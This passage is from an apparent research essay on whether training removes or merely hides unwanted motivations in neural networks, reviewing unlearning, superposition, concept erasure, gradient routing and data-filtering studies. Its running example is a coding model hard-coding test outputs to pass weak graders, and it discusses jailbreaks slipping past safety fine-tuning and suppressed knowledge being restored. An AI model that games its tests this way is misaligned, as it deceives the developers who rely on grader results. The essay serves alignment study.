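Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out this planner, even if it seems contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Given any explanation of the agent's behavior, we can reverse the sign of the reward function and use a planner that reverses it again before planning. The policy is the same, and the program is at most slightly longer. The explanation that an agent pursues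 a goal well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that it has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible. Another very simple explanation is that the agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does at every moment.

These results depend on the choice of programming language, since someone could design a language that makes the intended explanation very short. Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanations people find sensible are more complex than these degenerate ones, because human biases are detailed. People disagree across cultures about what counts as rational, and the same person may change their answer if the questions come in a different order.

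This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one in CoinRun, which researchers could settle by moving the coin. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do wherever the coin was placed, and still can't separate the agent's goal from its planner.

A want together with an equal counter-want is even harder to detect. If one part of an agent values full marks at +1 and another part values them at −1 in all the same situations, the two values add up to zero before any planning starts. Even an observer who knew the planner and could work out the total reward function would find no trace of either want. We can detect opposed wants from behavior only if they differ in some way, for example if only one of them depends on a context feature. The coffee drinker who resists coffee in the afternoon is easy to recognize because the two wants have different effects at other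 times of day.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we interpret other people's behavior using shared assumptions about what is rational and what others are likely to want, and that we can't learn these assumptions from observation alone. With a neural network we can also look at the weights, which lets us rule out many contrived explanations. But the weights aren't labeled, so in the two-weight model v = −2 could be either an aversion to hard-coding or a prediction that this grader catches it. To tell which, we would need to know how v responds when the network gets new information about the grader, and the equation for s doesn't include that.

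Two explanations can predict the same behavior and still differ in a way that matters, if they attribute different goals. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which discusses Armstrong and Mindermann's result, compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favor either theory over the other, but this is harmless because both make the same predictions. Preferences are different because people may want to act on them. An AI built to maximize the goal from one explanation could act very differently from an AI built to maximize the goal from the other. One reply to the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. An AI might infer that drinking coffee is the mistake, or that avoiding heroin is, since a person who tried heroin would then seem to want it.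 With a suitable account of human error, either inference fits everything the person does.

The two networks are like the two physical theories while developers run them only on inputs where p = 1. They become more like the two sets of preferences when someone edits their weights, trains them further, or reuses part of one in another system.

### Cancelling in real networks

Researchers have looked for both processes in language models, though mostly for facts rather than motivations. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, training that aims to make a model lose particular information. They made a Llama model with 3 billion parameters unlearn facts about celebrities. To see how the model had changed, they measured each neuron's influence on the correct answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that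 activation. The sign of the result shows whether the neuron supports the answer (positive) or works against it (negative).

Yang and colleagues then compared how much positive influence the training had removed with how much negative influence it had added. In the two-weight model, this comparison would give 1 removed and 1 added with one context feature, and 0.2 removed and 1.8 added with nine. For most of the unlearning methods they tried, they found that the added negative influence was substantially larger than the removed positive influence. They call the neurons responsible *spurious unlearning neurons*.

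The measure can be misleading because a probability P responds to a change in its score in proportion to P(1 − P), which is about 0.05 when P is 95% and about 0.22 when P is 33%. If unlearning lowers the probability of an answer from near certainty to something like a guess, both positive and negative influences can look larger even if the neurons contribute no more than before. This would hide some of the lost positive influence and exaggerate the added negative influence. It could also partly explain why positive influences rose as well after one method, *gradient difference*. Yang and colleagues call this rise surprising, and it differs from the two-weight model, where the original push can only fall.

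Their stronger evidence comes from an intervention. They created SSIUU by adding a term to gradient difference that keeps negative influences close to their existing values. In the small model this amounts to holding v at zero, so only w can change and all of the drive has to shrink. They then retrained models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest, which the models had all answered wrongly before retraining. They also tried retraining on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to the facts.

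| Model and retraining data | Accuracy after gradient difference | Accuracy after SSIUU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, a tenth of the forgotten facts | 48% | 15% |
| Qwen, a tenth of the forgotten facts | 28% | 5% |
| Llama, unrelated instructions | 33% | 13% |
| Qwen, unrelated instructions | 23% | 13% |

Preventing the cancelling made the facts harder to recover, as we would expect if the models had been hiding them by cancelling. However, the questions had three options, so random guessing would score 33%, and only the 48% in the table clearly shows that knowledge came back. The figures are also the highest scores over several learning rates. *Gradient ascent*, which just raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten, gives clearer examples. With this method, the Llama model recovered to 68% after training on a tenth of the facts, and a Qwen model recovered to 64% after training only on unrelated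 instructions.

A second dataset, about invented authors, avoids the guessing problem by scoring answers on their overlap with the correct text. One method lowered the score from 90 to 20, but retraining on a tenth of the material raised it back to 87. SSIUU again did better than gradient difference, scoring 32 compared with 45 after the same retraining, but it had no advantage when the retraining used unrelated instructions.

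Yang and colleagues also tried to read answers from the middle of the network. They converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities and checked whether the correct answer was more probable than a random wrong one. If the network had no information about the answer, accuracy would be 50%. After gradient difference, accuracy in the later layers was only about 20%. Accuracy that far below chance means those layers must still carry some information about which answer is correct. After SSIUU, accuracy was close to 50%.

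The argument about shared steps applies to both unlearning a fact and penalizing a behavior, because both adjust weights according to how those weights affect outputs. But a motivation might involve more of the network than a fact about a celebrity, and Yang and colleagues worked with fairly small models, so none of this shows that penalties cancel motivations.

### Blocking a drive without opposing it

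In the same experiments, most of the new negative influence appeared in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens the network draws information from. Changes to these parts can stop the information from arriving instead of subtracting its effect at the end. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, had already found this kind of mechanism in models trained to refuse unsafe requests.

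They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on, since neither part alone makes a request unsafe. Designing a bicycle is safe, and so is giving the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. They trained small networks on this language, applied three kinds of safety training, and ran similar tests on Llama models where they could. The safety training changed the weights very little, and the change mainly moved unsafe inputs toward the *null space* of a layer's weights, which is the set of inputs that those weights map to zero. The layer processed safe inputs much as before. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, produced activations that resembled those of safe inputs, so they did not trigger this shift.

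We can add a gate like this to the small model by writing the drive as s = w(1 − g·p), where g starts at 0 and the gate is fully closed at g = 1. Gradient descent with small steps now keeps w² − (1 − g)² fixed at 3. When the gate closes, the drive at p = 1 is zero and w is √3, or about 1.73. So 87% of the original drive remains when p = 0, compared with 50% when the network could only subtract. Unlike a counter-push, a closed gate does not need to match the strength of what it blocks, so the drive at p = 1 would still be zero if w later doubled.

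This also complicates the idea that suppression is a contest between two opposed motivations. In the gated network, the original push has no effect in one kind of context, and nothing pushes toward honest work or away from hard-coding. Jain and colleagues studied refusals rather than motivations, and some of their models are now old, but their result suggests that searching only for opposing influences could miss part of the suppression.

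More recent research on reinforcement learning doesn't settle which process dominates. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single dominant direction in each matrix of weight changes accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. But in the two-weight model, shrinking and cancelling are each a movement in a single direction, so we can't infer from the simplicity of a change whether it shrank the original push or cancelled it. Their result is also about abilities that training improved, not behavior that it penalized.

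Other researchers measure how common a trait is at each stage of training. In a small simulation, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only the quality of an action, and traits that tended to occur in low-quality actions became rarer even though the reward didn't include them. A trait that no action displayed could not become more or less common. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* lists whether training against misaligned preferences will fail among its central questions. Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. A rate measured in the training context can show how quickly a penalty reduces hard-coding, but not whether w has shrunk, because the shrunk and the cancelled network have the same rate there. To distinguish the two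 networks, researchers using such a framework would have to define the trait by the network's activations or weights, or measure the rate where p = 0.

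## What removal can mean when a representation is shared with useful abilities

In the two-weight model, w only pushed toward hard-coding, so training could shrink it to zero without harming anything else. A real network may use the same activations for a motivation and for useful abilities. Deleting those activations would then damage the abilities too, so removing the motivation requires deciding exactly what must be deleted and how much damage is acceptable.

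### More features than dimensions

The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property that the network represents there, such as "this text is about dogs" or "this grader checks only five inputs". Many features seem to correspond to directions in the space, and a stronger feature moves the activations further along its direction. Anthropic researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Moving along a direction usually changes many neurons at once, which makes the representation distributed.

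In four dimensions, at most four directions can all be at right angles to each other. If a network represents more than four features there, some directions must overlap, so one feature will look slightly like another. This is called superposition. It works well only when features are rare, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together and later layers can filter out the faint false signals. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When most features were present at once, the network represented 30 of them with one neuron each and left out the rest.

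Two features can share a single axis, with A increasing the value along it and B decreasing it. Later layers can then treat a positive value as A and a negative value as B, but this fails when both are present. If A has strength 0.6 and B has strength 0.3, the value is 0.3, the same as if A were present alone at strength 0.3, so later layers can't distinguish the two cases from that value.

### Deleting a shared direction

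Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used this arrangement to study whether a network that stops outputting a feature has lost it. Their network receives 16 features, each absent 90% of the time and otherwise between 0.2 and 1 in strength. An encoder compresses these into four numbers, and a decoder estimates all 16 from them. Each output is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus a constant bias, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. In the main experiments, they fixed the encoder so that features A and B point in exactly opposite directions. We can think of A as the useful ability and B as the thing to remove.

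They also trained 1,200 networks without imposing any geometry. A and B ended up in nearly opposite directions in 5% of the networks trained on data where they occurred independently, and in 48% of those trained on data where they never occurred together. Keeping them apart also made each slightly rarer, so co-occurrence was not the only difference between the two groups. Networks can therefore put two features on one axis just because they rarely occur together, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

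Suppose an engineer wants to delete B with a linear edit, which multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix, and leave A exactly as it was. Let ρ be the overlap between the two directions, meaning the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 at right angles, 1 if the directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Deleting everything along B's direction leaves only the part of A at right angles to B, which has length √(1 − ρ²) if A's length was 1. To restore A, the edit has to stretch this part by a factor of

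1/√(1 − ρ²)

Samanta and colleagues prove that no linear edit can delete B and preserve A with a smaller stretch. The stretch factor is 2.3 at an overlap of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. The edit also stretches everything else in that direction, including noise and other features. If the engineer limits the stretch to a factor of 2 at an overlap of 0.99, deleting B completely will displace A by at least 72% of its length. At an overlap of 1 or −1, A has no component outside B's direction to stretch, so every linear edit that deletes B also deletes A.

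### Erasing what a linear predictor can find

A weaker standard of removal requires only that a certain kind of predictor can't detect B. *LEACE* (2023) makes this standard precise for linear predictors, which take a weighted sum of the activations and add a constant. A constant guess does as well as any linear predictor exactly when the average activations are the same whether the concept is present or absent. The proof uses the fact that, under the usual convex measures of error, a linear predictor does no better on the real activations than it would if each were replaced with the average for its class. If the averages are equal, the replaced activations are all identical, so the predictor can only make a constant guess.

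The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the directions that correlate with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling. To erase a concept from a whole network, it repeats this at every layer.

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Suppose an activation is 0 when a concept is absent, and +1 or −1 equally often when it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the activation reveals the concept every time. Later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they might be able to use this information too. LEACE also doesn't guarantee that other features will be protected. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports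 that related one-step formulas for erasing objects and styles noticeably damage other concepts, even though the formulas include a term meant to preserve them.

Samanta and colleagues compared several ways of getting rid of B in the same 30 networks. They measured how well the networks detected B by the probability that an input with B gets a higher B output than an input without it, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

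| Change to the network | Detection of B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| Apply LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Multiply the B output by 1/17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Train the B output to stay low | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Deleting the shared direction more than doubled the error on A, and LEACE did almost as much damage. Training the output to stay low could not affect A, because each output has its own weights and bias and the encoder was frozen. When features overlap, an engineer who judges success by the outputs would therefore prefer suppression to either deletion.

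### Bringing the feature back with one number

The training that silenced B kept the original reward for reporting it correctly and added a penalty 16 times as heavy on any B output. If B has strength t, the output with the lowest total loss is t/17. This output is faint, but a close look can still recover everything it reported about B before. Multiplying the original output by 1/17 gives the same result, and detection stays at 0.853.

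In practice, training usually overshot and pushed the sum below zero, where ReLU sets it to zero. Once the output is zero on every input, its gradient is also zero, so further training doesn't change it. Similarly, a penalty on hard-coding has no further effect once hard-coding disappears from the samples.

Samanta and colleagues then restored a single number, the B output's bias from before the suppression. Across 100 networks, average detection rose from 0.505 to 0.815. With a threshold that allows about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, compared with 1% before the repair. In the 30 networks from the table, restoring the decoder weights without the bias raised detection only to 0.557, so the change in bias caused most of the loss in detection. Detection returned to 0.811 even when the directions for A and B were at right angles, so recovering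 B didn't depend on it sharing an axis with A.

The fixed encoder guaranteed that information about B would survive. The experiment showed how little it took to make the network use that information again. In all 100 networks, B still raised its own sum, but the sum stayed below zero.

They also tried a repair that took the absolute value of the clipped sum instead of restoring the bias. This turns large negative numbers into large outputs, and the repair fails. The figures below are invented to show what goes wrong.

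| Input | Sum before clipping | Suppressed output | Bias raised by 0.4 | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A alone | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

B pushes the sum up and A pushes it down, so the sum is furthest below zero when only A is present. Taking the absolute value reverses the order, so the network's output for B is strongest in that case. In the real networks, this repair reduced the error on inputs with B from 0.397 to 0.229, almost as far as restoring the bias did (0.223). On inputs without B, the error rose from zero to 0.912, and overall detection was 0.159, far worse than guessing. Someone who tested only inputs with B would have thought that both repairs worked.

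The same mistake is possible with motivations. Suppose an engineer edits some weights in the penalized coding model, and it starts to hard-code again. If the edit uncovered an old motivation to get full marks, the model should hard-code when the grader is weak and solve the problem when the grader would catch hard-coding. If it hard-codes equally often in both cases, the edit has probably created a new habit instead.

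Restoring the bias also doesn't work in every network. When the decoder had an extra layer that could change during suppression, restoring the bias brought detection back only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 originally. In a network with a smoother function in place of ReLU, suppression reduced the typical size of the B output by 95%, but detection barely fell, from 0.853 to 0.851.

### When other training finishes the job, or undoes it

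The results changed a lot when the encoder could also learn during suppression. The strength with which B entered the hidden numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias left detection at 0.501. The score of a linear probe, a separate predictor trained on the hidden numbers, fell from 0.867 to 0.511. B was gone by most tests, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931. That score fell to 0.502 when the researchers added noise equal to 10% of the hidden numbers' original typical size, so too little information about B remained to survive a small disturbance.

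Most of this came from training the other 15 outputs, not from the penalty. Samanta and colleagues took the networks in which they had suppressed B with a fixed encoder and continued training only those 15 outputs, this time letting the encoder change. B's strength fell to 0.0025, even though they no longer penalized the B output. When they repeated this without ever presenting B, its strength stayed at exactly 0.2. When they trained the B output alone, it fell only to 0.176.

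B occurred independently of the other features, so it carried no information about them, but it shared their four dimensions and added noise to their estimates. Samanta and colleagues show that, if the rest of the network stays fixed, the extra error grows with the square of B's contribution, and gradient descent shrinks whatever part of B affects the other outputs and leaves the rest unchanged. So sharing space with useful abilities can speed up a feature's removal, provided the feature only interferes with them. If B had helped to predict the other features, the same training would have tended to preserve some of it.

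In other small networks, training on unrelated material brings back what someone tried to erase. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to evaluate logical formulas. A formula might be true if variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true, or if 0, 3, 7 and 9 are, and so on. Each group of variables is a clause, which stands for one concept. The networks are small enough that researchers can read the clauses directly from the weights, an approach called combinatorial interpretability. "Positive" neurons have large weights on the variables of the clauses they detect, while "negative" neurons cancel false alarms caused by stray variables.

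Kodama and colleagues used three methods to erase one clause, adjusting them so that the networks could still recognize the other clauses. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the clause. The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original only on data that doesn't involve the clause. The researchers then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the data. The table gives the median time until the networks could again identify 80% of the examples of the erased clause, counting only the runs that reached 80%.

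| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | No run recovered | No run recovered |

After gradient ascent or the task vector method, the weights that encoded the clause pointed in almost the same direction as before. In the distilled networks, the encoding was unrelated to the original, and the clause was much harder to bring back.

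Retraining on other clauses might have restored the erased one by accident, if the erasure was so shallow that any small change could undo it. Kodama and colleagues tested this by comparing the weight changes in retraining with those in erasure. On average, more than 90% of each change lay along the same line as the erasure. For a clause with four variables, a random change would average about 42%. This measure doesn't distinguish reversing the erasure from extending it, but the clause came back, so the weights were presumably returning to where they had been. The weights for the other clauses returned in the same way. A likely explanation is that erasing one clause had slightly disturbed the others, and repairing them repaired the erased clause too.

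In both studies, researchers kept training a network on things other than the target, with opposite results. In Samanta and colleagues' networks, the suppression had changed only B's own output, and what remained of B interfered with the other outputs. In Kodama and colleagues' networks, the erasure had changed parts of the network that the other clauses needed. Developers usually keep training a model after a penalty, so either could happen to a motivation. We can predict which only if we know whether the shared representation helps or hinders the abilities it overlaps with.

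### How entangled are real networks?

Both studies use tiny networks with artificial features, and researchers disagree about whether large language models are as entangled. The argument for expecting entanglement is that training finds weights that are useful for prediction without organizing them by capability, so each weight ends up supporting many behaviors. On this view, what people see as a single capability or tendency results from the whole network, and removing it would mean rebuilding much of the network.

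*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, challenged part of this picture. Cammarata had helped to find the original example of superposition, an image network that seemed to store a car feature in dog neurons, but now thinks it was a misreading because nothing later in the network reads the combination. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have expanded from one thing to others connected with it. For example, one began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against relying on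 a single score.

Later work partly supports this view. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

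Other papers report less order. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still treats neurons as mixtures. It adds that even a perfect list of features wouldn't untangle the weights, because features are connected through a space with too few dimensions, and a large weight can link two features that never interact. A penalty acts on weights, so it could have messy effects even in a network whose neurons are clean.

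The dispute matters less for removal than it might seem, because a neuron with one function can still have many uses. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John". It helps the model name both John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the writer of one of the Gospels. The neuron is easy to understand, but an engineer who deleted it to remove knowledge of password cracking would also interfere with the model's recall of a fact about the Bible. In the coding model, a neuron that detects weak graders could be just as easy to understand, and both hard-coding and honest auditing could depend on it.

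Counting poles separately also hides the kind of sharing that Samanta and colleagues studied. If a neuron's positive side represented A and its negative side represented B, Cammarata would count two clean poles, but deleting the neuron would delete both features. An engineer could remove B alone by deleting only the negative activations, as long as A and B didn't occur together. This edit is nonlinear, so the proof about linear edits doesn't apply to it. Readable neurons would make such edits easier to find than they are in a network where nobody knows which features share a direction.

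### Is a motivation easier to separate than knowledge?

A motivation may be easier to remove than knowledge of a subject. Such knowledge consists of many facts, which a network can often recall by several routes, and it overlaps with knowledge of neighboring subjects. To remove it, we have to remove the representation itself. A motivation might be much smaller. To remove the coding model's push toward full marks, it would be enough to break the connection between recognizing a weak grader and choosing to exploit it. The model could keep its representation of weak graders and its ability to write hard-coded programs.

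*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some support for this. Shone and Dunlap found that adding the outputs of selected neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as using directions trained for the purpose. They also found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, reuses functions that neurons already had. If reinforcement learning does the same, a new motivation may consist mostly of old parts joined by new connections, and those connections would be the natural thing to remove. But Shone and Dunlap also report that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, so current methods may not be able to remove only those connections.

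The obstacle to removing a motivation may depend on which account of motivation is right. If a motivation is a bundle of shards, developers may have to break many connections, and missing one would leave part of the motivation in place. If it is one favored outcome, there may be only one thing to remove, but many useful abilities could depend on it. Passing a sound grader usually requires solving the problem, so the motivation to get full marks may be most of what makes the model work hard on ordinary tasks. Training on those tasks would then preserve the motivation, unlike feature B, which only got in the way. To remove the motivation without making the model worse at those tasks, the developers would first have to give the model another reason to solve problems.

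### Training a network so that parts come apart

Developers can also arrange the separation in advance. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to choose which weights learn from which examples. Developers set aside part of the network and label the examples that teach what they may later want to remove. During training, they stop those examples from updating the rest of the network. Afterwards, they delete the reserved part. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the aim was to split a network's representation into two halves that shared no features.

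A version of the two-weight model shows why this helps. Let the drive toward hard-coding be s = w + r, where r is the reserved weight, and suppose that flawed training raises s from 0 to 2. Without routing, both weights rise to 1, so deleting r leaves half of the drive. With perfect routing, only r changes, so deleting it removes the whole drive. If the developers fail to label a random 10% of the hard-coding episodes, those episodes raise both weights while the rest raise only r. w then ends at about 0.18, so 9% of the drive remains after r is deleted.

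Blocking updates can slow learning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared several versions of the method and found that a model trained with the original version finished with about the same loss that a model trained on weakly filtered data had reached 20% of the way through its training. A variant called selective gradient masking gave a better balance between losing the target knowledge and keeping the rest, including knowledge of subjects close to biology. *Gradient Routing* describes choosing what to route where as a matter of intuition and trial and error, much like designing a network's architecture. The reserved part has to be large enough to hold what it must learn, and the split has to suit the way the network tends to learn.

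*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach from knowledge to behavior learned through reinforcement, which is closer to the case of the coding model. The approach still depends on how episodes are labeled. If developers label episodes because the model hard-coded its answers, the reserved weights will learn whatever those episodes reinforce, which could be a habit of hard-coding, a push toward full marks, or some of both. If ordinary episodes with sound graders also strengthen the push toward full marks, part of it will develop outside the reserved weights, and deleting those weights won't remove that part.

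Routing does help with Handfield and Bird's privileging problem, which is to find a principled reason to pick out one component of a system. Developers set that component's boundary before the motivation exists, so "the part that learned from these episodes" refers to something definite. They can do this only for motivations they expect and can recognize in the training data.

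## Representing a behavior in order to avoid it

Like developers who use gradient routing, the network itself may need to recognize what it is supposed to keep out. To avoid hard-coding on tasks unlike any it has seen, it seems to need some way of telling which programs count as hard-coding, so it would have to represent the very behavior that the penalty was supposed to get rid of. If X is the behavior to avoid, we can state the worry as an argument with four premises:

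1. To avoid X reliably in unfamiliar situations, a network has to tell which of its possible plans amount to X.
2. To tell this, it needs a representation of X.
3. If the network has general skills, a small change could make that representation steer it toward X instead of away from it.
4. Training has removed X only if no small change would bring it back.

Together, these premises imply that no skilled network that reliably avoids X can be rid of it. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

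### Avoiding something that never comes up

Most people at a dinner party don't need to check their plans for arson, because nothing they want makes setting a fire worth considering. A coding model could be similar. If all its choices come from trying to solve the problem, a program that just lists five outputs never becomes a candidate, so the model doesn't need a detector to reject it.

Such a model can still hard-code by accident. Suppose the project folder contains a file of saved results that happen to be the expected outputs of the tests. Loading saved results is a normal way to save time, so the model loads them and passes the tests without solving anything. How often such accidents happen depends on the behavior. For example, it is easier to accidentally mislead someone by leaving out a detail than to accidentally set fire to curtains.

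Accidents like this seem common in image generators. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models produced unsafe images even when their training data contained nothing that the safety filter had labeled unsafe. The rate was 23.1% when the training images were real rather than synthetic. The problem persisted with a different filter, so images that one filter missed probably don't explain it. Fine-tuning on safe images alone raised the rate in every condition. The models likely produce unsafe images because many such images combine things that are harmless elsewhere. A network can therefore produce X without having seen examples of it, and may be unable to detect the mistake without those examples.

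### Ignorance, indifference and aversion

A network that doesn't do X may be ignorant of it, indifferent to it or averse to it. An ignorant network can't detect that a plan amounts to X. An indifferent network can detect this, but doing so doesn't affect its choice. An averse network is less likely to choose a plan when it detects that the plan amounts to X.

We can describe all of these with one equation. Let s be the score of a hard-coded program minus the score of an honest one:

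s = u + m·d

The variable d is how strongly the network represents that the program is hard-coded, from 0 to 1, and m is how much this counts for or against the program. The term u covers everything else that favors the program, such as how quick it is to write. An ignorant network has d = 0, an indifferent one has m = 0, and an averse one has a negative m, such as −5. If these are the only two options, the softmax function gives the following rates of hard-coding.

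| Network | Ordinary task (u = −6) | Severe time limit (u = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant (d = 0) | 0.2% | 88% |
| Indifferent (d = 1, m = 0) | 0.2% | 88% |
| Averse, with full recognition (d = 1, m = −5) | 0.002% | 5% |
| Averse, with weak recognition (d = 0.3, m = −5) | 0.06% | 62% |

Developers would hardly notice a difference between these networks on ordinary tasks. When a new situation makes the shortcut attractive, only an aversion to it helps, and only to the extent that the network recognizes the shortcut in its new form. So the premise that reliable avoidance needs a detector is close to true for networks that might acquire a reason to do X, though it is false for networks that never have one.

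The ignorant and indifferent networks choose the same programs here, but we can tell them apart by asking questions and giving instructions. The indifferent network can correctly say whether a program is hard-coded and can follow an instruction not to hard-code. The ignorant network can do neither until someone explains what to look for. An averse network should also give something up to avoid X without being told to, for example by leaving a task unfinished and reporting that the tests are too weak.

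### Filtering out bad examples or labeling them

Developers who want a network to be ignorant of X can filter examples of X out of its training data. If they want it to be averse to X, they can keep the examples and mark them as bad.

The best evidence for filtering comes from work on specialized knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data and then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed material and as well as unfiltered models on unrelated questions. Further training on the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, did not undo the effect, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within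 several hundred steps. The filtered models come close to meeting the requirement that no small change bring X back.

But the filtering had removed a capability without making the models averse to using it. They could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open protein models was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning.

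Rude or hateful language is different, because a model can assemble it from ordinary words. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of deliberately adding such text to training data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts activations away from toxicity as the model writes, in the parts of the network where a probe detects toxicity most accurately. The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to a set of prompts called Toxigen.

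| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan data made the untreated model more toxic but every treated model less toxic. The last row exaggerates the advantage, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one. At those settings, the 4chan model's toxicity was 8.2 on Toxigen, against 19.8 for the clean model, but 14.3 against 13.3 on a second set of prompts. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets, and the damage to the two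 models was nearly equal. The benefit of steering began to shrink above 10% 4chan data.

Li and colleagues think that the forum posts gave the model a cleaner representation of toxicity. They tested a toy network with twelve features in only four dimensions, which forces features to overlap (superposition). As examples of a rare feature became more common, that feature overlapped less with the others. In the language models, probes detected toxicity slightly more accurately when the models had been trained on 4chan posts. The toxic examples thus strengthened both the model's tendency toward toxicity and the representation that the treatments could use against it. Without the treatments, adding such data makes the model worse.

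The forum posts carried no labels. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote some harmful web pages to explain what was wrong with them, turned others into dialogues that end in a refusal, and inserted a tag to mark passages as potentially unsafe. While their 1.7-billion-parameter model writes, a search procedure can avoid harmful text by detecting it, favoring continuations after which the model is unlikely to predict the tag. The share of attacks that drew out harmful text fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but they also filtered the data, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the drop came from the model's ignorance of harmful material and how much from the labels.

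*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) separates the two more clearly. Its experiments measured how often models chose misaligned actions when answering questions about AI behavior.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The improvement may not come from aversion, though. Documents in which AIs act well might teach a model to recognize and reject bad actions, or they might just teach it other things to do, so that bad actions rarely come up as options. To find out which, researchers would have to test the model where the bad action is the easiest way to achieve its goal.

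### How much does a detector have to represent?

A network can avoid a behavior by representing something broader or simpler than that behavior. A coding model that never opens the file with the test cases will rarely hard-code their outputs, and it only has to recognize the file. Reversing this avoidance would only make the model open the file. The drawback is that the model also can't open the file for good reasons, such as checking the format of the input. Maini and colleagues found a modest drawback of this kind, since their safer models sometimes refused harmless requests.

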